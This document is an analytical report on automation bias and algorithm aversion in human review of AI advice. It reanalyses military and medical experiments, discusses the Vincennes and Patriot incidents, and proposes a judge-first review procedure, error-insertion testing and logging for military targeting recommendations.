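In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to test whether people with military training misjudge machine advice as often as civilians do. The director of an introductory course in international relations invited 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Of these, 236 completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

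Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then five easier real rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer in the real rounds, and features in the pictures were partly or completely hidden.

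After answering, people usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers said the adviser had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. People could keep their answer or change it. About half of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong. To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check it against the picture.

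| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if these were half | About 8% | About 18% |
| Regression estimate, wrong advice only | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |

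The published rates of 3.9% and 9.0% divide the errors by all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The number of rounds shows this, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions would give about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the study. The regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. Leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly halves the denominator and so doubles the rate. The higher rates are more useful to an overseer because they measure how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

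Even these figures may be too low, because the researchers did not count cases in which someone first chose the wrong answer and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, leaving no reason to switch. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If each group's first answers were right as often in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets who started with a correct answer gave it up on bad advice about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three.

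The civilians' score of 52% also makes their behaviour look less foolish, because there were only two possible answers and guessing would have scored about 50%. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from an aid that might be more accurate. Some of what the study counts as automation bias among civilians may be people following the advice because they knew they were bad at recognizing aircraft.

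### The 44% who "rejected" good advice

The study's figure for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were about equally averse and that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

But the 44.4% is again a share of all 516 rounds. The cadets' 229 "rejections" can only come from the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right, which would mean they rejected correct advice 89% of the time. For the civilians, the 718 "rejections" give a rate of about 90%.

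A person can reject correct advice only if her first answer was wrong. If the cadets had guessed, they would have been wrong at first in about 129 of the 258 rounds, so real rejections could not have exceeded 25% of the 516. At their practice accuracy of 77%, the maximum would be about 12%. The 44.4% is possible only if the coding counts a cadet as rejecting the AI's advice when she answered "hostile", heard the AI agree and kept her answer. The researchers count advice as followed only when a person switches to match it, which would have this effect. They also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

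The true rate of aversion in the experiment is therefore unknown, though anyone with the full data could calculate it quickly. The comparison between cadets and civilians is also in doubt, because the civilians made more mistakes at first and so had more chances to reject good advice. The cadets may have been less averse than the civilians, which would support the hypothesis that the researchers thought the data had contradicted.

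Refusing good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who under their flight manual must keep their hands off the stick when launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer holds the right angle better than they can, and a pilot who corrects it by hand is more likely to crash.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues lean towards military training as the explanation for the gap in automation bias, but admit that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. About 14% of those tested answered both quiz questions on the subject correctly, compared with 0.3% of the much larger public sample from which the civilians came. The cadets were more positive than the civilians about AI's benefits but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

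The regression gives this explanation little support, though. Once the model accounts for whether someone is a cadet or a civilian, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores make a measurable difference to how often people follow wrong advice, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. That leaves something else about being a cadet, which could be training, the selection of applicants, or taking a military task more seriously than an online panel does. The whole result also depends on 20 errors by cadets, and a few careless cadets could have made several each.

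The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it is sensible to trust a tested tool more. But if a supplier overstates its testing, officers who pay attention to such descriptions may be misled more than people who ignore them.

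The study has other limits. Cadets are not yet officers, and those who volunteered may have been more interested than the rest. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The researchers answer that recognizing an aircraft did not change in that time. This is true of the pictures, but the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to people in 2025. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice. Such errors matter in cases like Site 114, where the detector gave no alert about harvesters because it had no label for them.

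### Nine thousand people in nine countries

The civilians were part of a larger survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, with the same aircraft. Overall, people changed their answer after 23% of the advice they received.

The main finding is that people with a middling knowledge of AI, from experience, study or the news, were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They interpret this to mean that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much,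 and experts trust it about the right amount.

The curve is fairly convincing, but Horowitz and Kahn's reading goes beyond what it shows. Their measure counts any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a low rate could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The experts changed their answers less often than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to AI. A separate analysis of people who did badly during practice supports their reading better. The share of this group who used the aid correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample also included few real experts.

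Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The adviser's description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to whether it had been tested. A headquarters that circulates a good test report may therefore reassure staff who already trust AI without persuading the sceptics.

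Most research on serving officers covers their stated attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues summarize surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which American military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but the operators in Skitka's experiment followed the aid even with correct gauges in front of them. An officer who sincerely favours strict oversight can still accept a bad target when tired.

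### Evidence from medicine

Doctors and nurses have worked with computer advice for decades, so medicine has better evidence on trained people doing their own jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies across several medical specialties, clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. An earlier review found that faulty systems made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely. This is presumably a relative increase, so a doctor who is wrong 20% of the time alone would be wrong about 25% of the time with bad advice.

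Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 trained pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time. The cadets' 8.3% is close to this, though the two tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

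Estimates of quantity have a problem that yes-or-no answers hide. A reviewer may never accept the machine's number and still move towards it, an effect called anchoring. Researchers measure it with

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose an officer thinks there are 40 people in a building, the software says 10, and she settles on 25. The weight she gave the software's estimate is (25 − 40) / (10 − 40), or 0.5. Half weight is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. But if her own estimate was right, her compromise is 15 people too low, and the log won't show that she accepted an error. In most research people give advice a weight of about 0.3, but family doctors assessing cancer risk gave an AI about 0.54. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own.

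AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes healthcare tests in which experts performed slightly better with AI when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. They often struggled to recognize its mistakes and recover from them. Average performance can hide this problem because the AI is usually right.

### Does hurry make people rely on the machine?

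Some experiments, including one by Stephen Rice and colleagues in 2008, suggest that people rely on machines more when they are in a hurry. But Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, in which people searched X-rays of luggage, as an example of people relying on an aid less under time pressure.

In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure did not make pathologists swap a correct estimate for a wrong one more often. But it did make them rely on the AI more, and the resulting errors were larger. A study that only counted the errors would have missed the effect of time pressure.

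The aircraft experiments can't settle the matter. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came last, and people had less time and saw less of the aircraft in them. Any of these could explain the difference.

Some of the conflict probably comes from how the task is laid out, because reading advice and checking it both take time. If the machine's answer is already on the screen and checking it means opening three files, a hurried person will accept the answer. If she has already made up her mind and the advice is one more thing to read, she will skip the advice. In both cases she keeps the belief that takes the least effort to hold. When people review a target list, that belief usually comes from the machine, but in a ship's control room during a fight it may come from a colleague who has just shouted it.

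### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot batteries, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the air | An airliner, climbing | Two friendly combat aircraft |
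| What the system showed | The correct height and a civilian code | An enemy missile |
| What the crew believed | A hostile fighter, descending to attack | An enemy missile |
| Where the contrary evidence was | On the ship's own displays | Mostly with other units |
| Deaths | 290 | 3 |

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. They had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missiles hitting it.

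The AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes recorded the aircraft's height and code correctly, but the crew had to work out what these meant. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to compare successive figures on a small display. The system never stated any advice for the crew to reject. They misjudged the information it gave them, and the way it was displayed made that easier. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Vincennes among four case studies of how software adds to the risk of accidents. He argues that in each case, decisions about software development by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to that risk.

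The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake. The system classified each aircraft as a missile, and its equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft also failed. A crew that believes a missile is coming has perhaps a minute to act. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote a report on the lessons for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose summary (CNAS, 2017) also attributes the failures to a complex mix of human and machine errors. Breaking Defense quoted Hawley that year as saying that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

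Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* compares nine enemy missile attacks with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew told only that the system classifies aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time would not know this. According to Breaking Defense, the real batteries launched 11 times, and two of those launches hit friendly aircraft.

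Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the difference between the two cases to the services. They describe the Army as running Patriot with a bias towards the system and the Navy as running AEGIS with a bias towards the human. On this view, a crew's trust comes largely from its training and procedures. Ding disagrees about Patriot, arguing that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction because it came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it.

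The two explanations concern different parts of the same accident. Better software might have classified the Tornado correctly, and then the crew's habits would not have mattered. But every system will eventually misclassify something, and what happens next depends on the crew. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people who operate air defences, examines the Tornado and Flight 655 together with the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and treats the problem as one of how people and machines work together. Comparing the cases also shows that it is dangerous to correct only one mistake, since an instruction to trust the displays might have saved Flight 655 but would not have helped the Tornado.

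### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Multiplying the cadets' 8.3% by the number of bad targets on a list would not give a reliable estimate of how many an officer would miss. About half the advice in that experiment was wrong. A system in use is presumably wrong much less often, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The cadets also worked for only 12 minutes, while an officer might use the same system for months and see it succeed thousands of times. War adds fear, fatigue and pressure from superior officers for an answer, which no experiment with bonus points can reproduce. But an officer who knows that a mistake could kill people may check more carefully than a student with a course credit at stake.

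Laboratory results are more useful for comparisons. Several point the same way, and it would be surprising if war reversed them:

- People follow some wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen.
- Those who are good at the task resist it better, so practice in recognizing launchers and sheds may protect a reviewer as much as a course on AI.
- What people hear about a system's testing can affect how far they trust it, whether or not it is true.

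The experiments are weaker evidence about organizations, because each participant worked alone. In a headquarters, superiors may order staff to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the strike on Minab, and it matters whether they assumed this or had been told it. The researchers suggest testing whole teams, as well as sergeants and older officers, who may behave differently from 22-year-old cadets.

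The order of the answers also differed, which probably makes the problem worse in practice than in the laboratory. The cadets each looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so following bad advice meant changing their minds. The artillery targeter saw the machine's answer first, so he had no answer of his own to give up and could agree with one click.

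## Designing the review and testing whether it catches errors

A headquarters can have reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's, but it then has to test whether doing so catches more errors. The procedure below is for recommendations that could lead to an attack, and staff can shorten it for less serious ones.

1. The reviewer gets the evidence without the system's label, score or rank. For Site 114, that means this morning's image at full size and every record within 500 metres, each with its date of last verification. She writes what she thinks the place is and how sure she is.
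2. The software shows the recommendation next to her answer, with a link from each claim to its source.
3. It also shows what speaks against the recommendation, such as conflicting records and sources that nobody has searched. She writes down the best reason she can find for thinking the recommendation is wrong.
4. She approves, rejects or delays. Each choice takes the same number of clicks, and she gives a reason for whichever she makes.
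5. If her first answer contradicts the recommendation, a second reviewer judges the same evidence without seeing either answer. The target stays off the list until new evidence settles the matter.

A fixed rule such as the 500-metre radius, rather than an AI, should select the evidence for the first step.

The reviewer also has to be able to reject or delay a target without penalty. There is little direct evidence on this, but if she has to spend an hour justifying each rejection to a colonel and can approve targets without explanation, the first four steps will not help much. A commander who overrules her should have to sign for the decision, and nobody should rank reviewers by how many targets they approve.

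### What judging first achieves

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three crimes and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system agreed with the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

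The first group then saw the wrong assessment too, and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43% of them gave the right final answer, compared with 34% of people who had seen the AI's assessment first, and a difference that small could be chance. Many people in the first group therefore gave up a correct answer they had just written. Few of them fully adopted the AI's answer (10 of 74), so most of those who went wrong must have ended up at "medium". A reviewer of Site 114 might similarly retreat from "machinery dealer" to "unclear". The software should therefore lock her first answer, and if that answer differs from the AI's, the second reviewer should step in even if the first has since changed her mind.

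Hiding the AI's assessment altogether would be a mistake. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's may take less time than commanders fear. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of animals with an AI's help. Eight wrote a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and eleven saw the findings immediately. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. When the AI reported a finding, those who judged first also reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others, so they relied on the AI less. But overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others.

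The radiologists who judged first also rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Having reviewers judge first can therefore lead them to ignore good advice, even as it protects them from bad advice. With only 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy or time.

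A larger experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupted them, for instance by making them wait for the suggestion.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
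|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% correct | 49% correct |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that forced people to think | 57% | 27% |

Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and designs that forced people to think recovered 19 of them. These designs did not reduce overall accuracy, but people found them more complex. The people who most wanted to use the system frequently also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a headquarters should not choose its review screen by asking the staff which one they prefer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise reports that the most effective designs are often the most frustrating.

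Cognitive forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of three forcing designs reduced the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, and they worked particularly badly for people who do not enjoy hard thinking. Most of the experiments on forcing also used ordinary volunteers doing invented tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that this is true of much of the field, which has left research disconnected from practice. The case for judging first is good enough to justify adopting it, but not to assume that it works in a particular headquarters.

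### Explanations, alternatives and confidence scores

Suppliers often promise that their system will explain its conclusions. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A paragraph on why the shed resembles a repair workshop is hard to check, but a reviewer needs only a few seconds to follow a link to the picture with the supposed launcher outlined. Someone who has worked on a farm might recognize it as an auger.

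The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others got one of three outputs from a language model: a diagnosis with no real explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with working alone, the step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, while the ranked list raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

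The list also led radiologists to repeat the model's errors more often. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% to 30% for the other two formats. This is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. A list from the model may make people feel that the alternatives have already been considered.

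Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because the model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning: it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though a regression that adjusted for the model's accuracy still showed one.

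The third step of the procedure therefore asks the reviewer to come up with her own objection instead of giving her a list of alternatives. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites research in which making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Hiding evidence to make her work harder lacks similar support. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they got only part of an explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions were less effective than complete ones.

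The wording of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, people read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Biased advice swayed them when it told them what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. By analogy, it is safer to show a reviewer "vehicle detected, type uncertain" than "recommend strike".

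Showing people an AI's confidence scores to tell them when to be careful may not improve their decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw the scores followed the AI more when its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A threshold can make matters worse by exaggerating small differences in confidence. In the study *Who Goes First?*, software flagged any finding with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 0.6 and 48% of those just over it, although the scores were almost the same. Among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the flags, the figures were 25% and 40%.

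The auger at Site 114 likewise got its label by a margin of only 0.04. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, combines colour codes with a statement of the model's usual accuracy. Colour codes add more cut-offs where a small difference in score changes what the reviewer sees. If someone has counted the test results, a plain sentence such as "of 100 earlier detections with this score, 48 were launchers" would be more useful to the reviewer.

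### A second person or a second machine

Suppose that 100 recommendations are wrong and each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If the checks are independent, the second catches 80% of the 20 that the first missed, and 4 errors remain. If the second check misses exactly what the first missed, because both use the same database, 20 remain and the second check has achieved nothing. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. If *m* is the share that each check misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 for none, 1 for complete), then

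share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With *m* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 errors in 100.

Software systems, including language models, can make the same mistakes even when they are developed separately. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, probably because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

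Adding a second person does not guarantee a more independent check than adding a second machine. Two analysts who read the same card about Site 114 both lack the directory line that is missing from it. If the second analyst can also see that a major has approved the target, she will be even more likely to miss the same errors as the first. A program that searches civilian records by coordinates may be a better second check than she is, though Palantir's new checking tools would add little if they read only the database that produced the error. But a person can notice things that nobody thought to program, such as a harvester, which a program cannot identify without a label for it.

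It makes sense to run a software check with different sources on every target, and to have the second person check targets where the harm would be greatest or where the software check disagrees. The headquarters can measure how much the second person's check adds by testing both checks on the same known errors and counting those that both miss.

The best evidence on combining separate judgements comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). In the scheme it describes, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers estimated how this would have worked using ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. The scheme beat the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's advice and then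 decides, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The average obscures a weakness that is serious for targeting, which is that the scheme did worse than giving people advice when the AI was wrong. It did better when the AI was right, as it was 77% of the time in these data, but was right about 12 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong. Where the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had formed their own view before seeing the wrong advice kept that view 80% of the time. The same cases seem to have been hard for everyone, as they were in Knight and Leveson's work.

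A majority vote would therefore let through about half of the errors that the first reviewer spotted. This may be acceptable for book reviews, one of the ten subjects, but not for a strike, so the last step of the procedure is to get new evidence, such as a picture taken at noon, instead of counting votes. Waiting for that evidence will delay strikes on some real targets and lose others, and a commander facing a launcher that is about to fire may reasonably choose the vote.

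Neither rule helps if the first reviewer and the machine make the same mistake, because no second person then looks at the case. Somebody should therefore also recheck a random sample of approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends to prevent rubber-stamping. The second position is also a good use of scarce senior analysts. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary AI advice, the weakest decision-makers gained 17 points with a strong tie-breaker and lost about one point with one as weak as themselves.

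### Testing with known errors

Airports test the people who screen luggage by adding pictures of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The software reveals the weapon as soon as the screener has answered. A headquarters can test its reviewers in a similar way during exercises, by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with sound ones. It should not do this in a live operation, where a fictitious target that reviewers miss could reach a gun crew.

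The inserted errors should resemble the ones people fear, such as a stale database entry, three reports copied from one source, or a summary that turns 0.54 into "probable". Some of the sound recommendations should look odd, to test whether reviewers reject good advice. The system should also be right for a while at the start, because reviewers in real work will have seen it succeed many times. These tests don't cover objects that fall below the cut-off and never reach the screen. To check those, somebody has to draw a random sample of them and have analysts judge it blind.

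Here is an invented result for 50 wrong recommendations and 150 sound ones:

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 46 |
| Sound recommendations | 135 | 15 |

The reviewers caught 92% of the errors and rejected 10% of the sound recommendations. Both numbers are needed to judge the review, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also stop the campaign.

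Reviewers caught 46 of 50 inserted errors, or 92%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 97%. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, because reviewers who miss 6% of errors in the long run would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty (0.94^50 is 4.5%). Ruling out a miss rate above 0.6% would take about 500 inserted errors without a miss. These calculations also assume that each error is an independent test. If five reviewers judged ten errors each and one of them was exhausted, the real uncertainty is larger.

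Comparing normal and high tempo requires even more cases. Suppose reviewers catch 46 of 50 errors at their usual pace and 40 of 50 when recommendations arrive five times as fast. The gap is 12 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 25, so it could be due to chance. With the same rates and 200 errors at each tempo, the interval would be about 5 to 19. Few exercises are that large, so headquarters should pool results from several. They should also record how far off each answer was, because the pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues made larger errors under time pressure, but not more of them.

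The rarity of errors in real use is harder to reproduce in a test. A quarter of the recommendations in the table are wrong, and people search better when there is often something to find. If only one in 50 were wrong, a test with 50 errors would need 2,500 recommendations, or 625 hours of review at 15 minutes each. A practical compromise is to use two kinds of test. A short test with many errors can compare two screen designs, but it will overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in use. Inserting occasional errors throughout longer exercises can be used to estimate that share.

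Scorers should not know which design or tempo a reviewer had. *Trust or Verify?*, a medical trial protocol, includes blinded scoring of this kind, and a military exercise could do the same.

### What training can do

All the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had first learned what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Some then received advice that contained errors. They scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free advice, according to AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter. The newsletter's conclusion that training alone cannot solve the problem is fair, but the trial can't show how much training helped, because both groups had it.

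A simple warning about AI error seems to reduce people's mistakes slightly. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted pictures by whether they contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of picture. People misjudged 4% of those pictures when working alone, 35% with the AI, and 32% with the AI and a warning. The warning had a clearer effect on the habits people carried into a second phase, where those who had received it misjudged 15% of such pictures, compared with 24% for those who had not. A five-minute briefing before a shift is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot replace the steps of the review.

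Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes is probably more useful. After each exercise she should see which inserted errors she missed and which record would have exposed them. She also needs practice without the system. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found growths called adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22% of those they did without the aid afterwards. Other changes could explain part of the drop, but a reviewer who never looks at an image without the AI's markings may well lose the ability to judge one. As Kahn points out, armed forces control their users' training and procedures more closely than most companies can, so they have less excuse for failing to provide this feedback and practice.

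### The intuition of experienced officers

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would rely more on the officer and less on the procedure, because they argue that good judgement can't be reduced to rules. An experienced officer gets to know a system as a handler knows a dog, and senses when it is near the limit of what it can do. She may also notice things no designer anticipated. For example, a system might correctly identify an enemy soldier bathing in a river but fail to detect why a person would hesitate to kill him.

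Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload deplete. They argue that a commander should avoid a system whose workings she can't inspect unless doing without it would exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions. This is a useful way to think about staffing, but it relies on tired people to know how tired they are, which they are bad at. Wood and Rebera accept that fatigue, bias and weak technical knowledge all limit what an officer should take on.

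Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

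In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, concluded together that intuition deserves trust only where the work has regular patterns and people learn quickly whether they were right. An artillery officer sees where the shells land, but a reviewer of target lists may never learn that a building listed as a shed was a shop, so twenty years of approvals may have made her more confident without improving her judgment much. Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more professional experience or more confidence in their own unaided estimates tended to rely less on the AI, while those more confident in their AI-assisted answers tended to rely on it more. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's recommendation is therefore a poor measure of how well she checked it.

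If an experienced officer feels that something is wrong with Site 114, she should be able to delay it for a day without proving why. But a feeling that a target is fine should not excuse a missing check. Some of her hunches will be false alarms, and after a few months the log will show whether acting on them was worth the lost time.

### What the log must hold

The pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared are a reason not to depend on interviews. An inquiry needs to reconstruct what the reviewer could have known, so the log of human decisions should contain at least the following:

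- the screen as she saw it, including the order of the list, with the versions of the models and the thresholds and weights in force
- her first answer, her final answer and the time of each, together with her reasons
- which records and images she opened, and which she did not
- how long she had been on shift and how many recommendations were waiting
- who else reviewed the target, what they could see of her answer, and who overruled or waived anything
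- rejected and delayed targets, with whatever staff later learned about them.

The last item is the easiest to forget. If the log holds only strikes, nobody can count the launchers that reviewers wrongly rejected as targets, and the next report will make caution appear to have no downside. The agents' logs, which record each query and discarded item, belong with this one under the same target number.

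A log has limits as evidence. It can show that a reviewer had an image open for four minutes, but not whether she studied it. People who must write 60 reasons a day will fall back on stock phrases, which is another argument for using the full procedure sparingly. And if staff expect every entry to be used against them, they will write to protect themselves. Aviation has dealt with this by keeping routine safety reports largely separate from discipline, and a headquarters could do the same for everything short of recklessness. Nobody who used the system should be able to edit the log, and it should be kept for years, since the failures behind the strike on Minab reportedly went back that far.

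### Signs of failing oversight

Someone has to read these records before there is an inquiry. Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation, so each needs a further check before anyone is blamed or reassured.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval times shrink as volume rises | Reviewers skip checks to keep up | The extra cases are easier, or a new screen saves time | Compare times for the same kind of target |
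| Hardly anyone rejects a recommendation | People click "accept" | The system is good, or analysts filter out bad cases earlier | Recheck a random sample of approvals |
| One reviewer makes most of the rejections | The others have stopped looking | She gets the hardest area | Swap the queues for a week |
| First answers almost always match the machine's | The label leaks into the evidence, for instance through a file name | Reviewers and system have both improved | Insert errors and inspect the evidence pack |
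| Many reasons have identical wording | Staff copy and paste | The targets really are alike | Read 20 of them beside the files |
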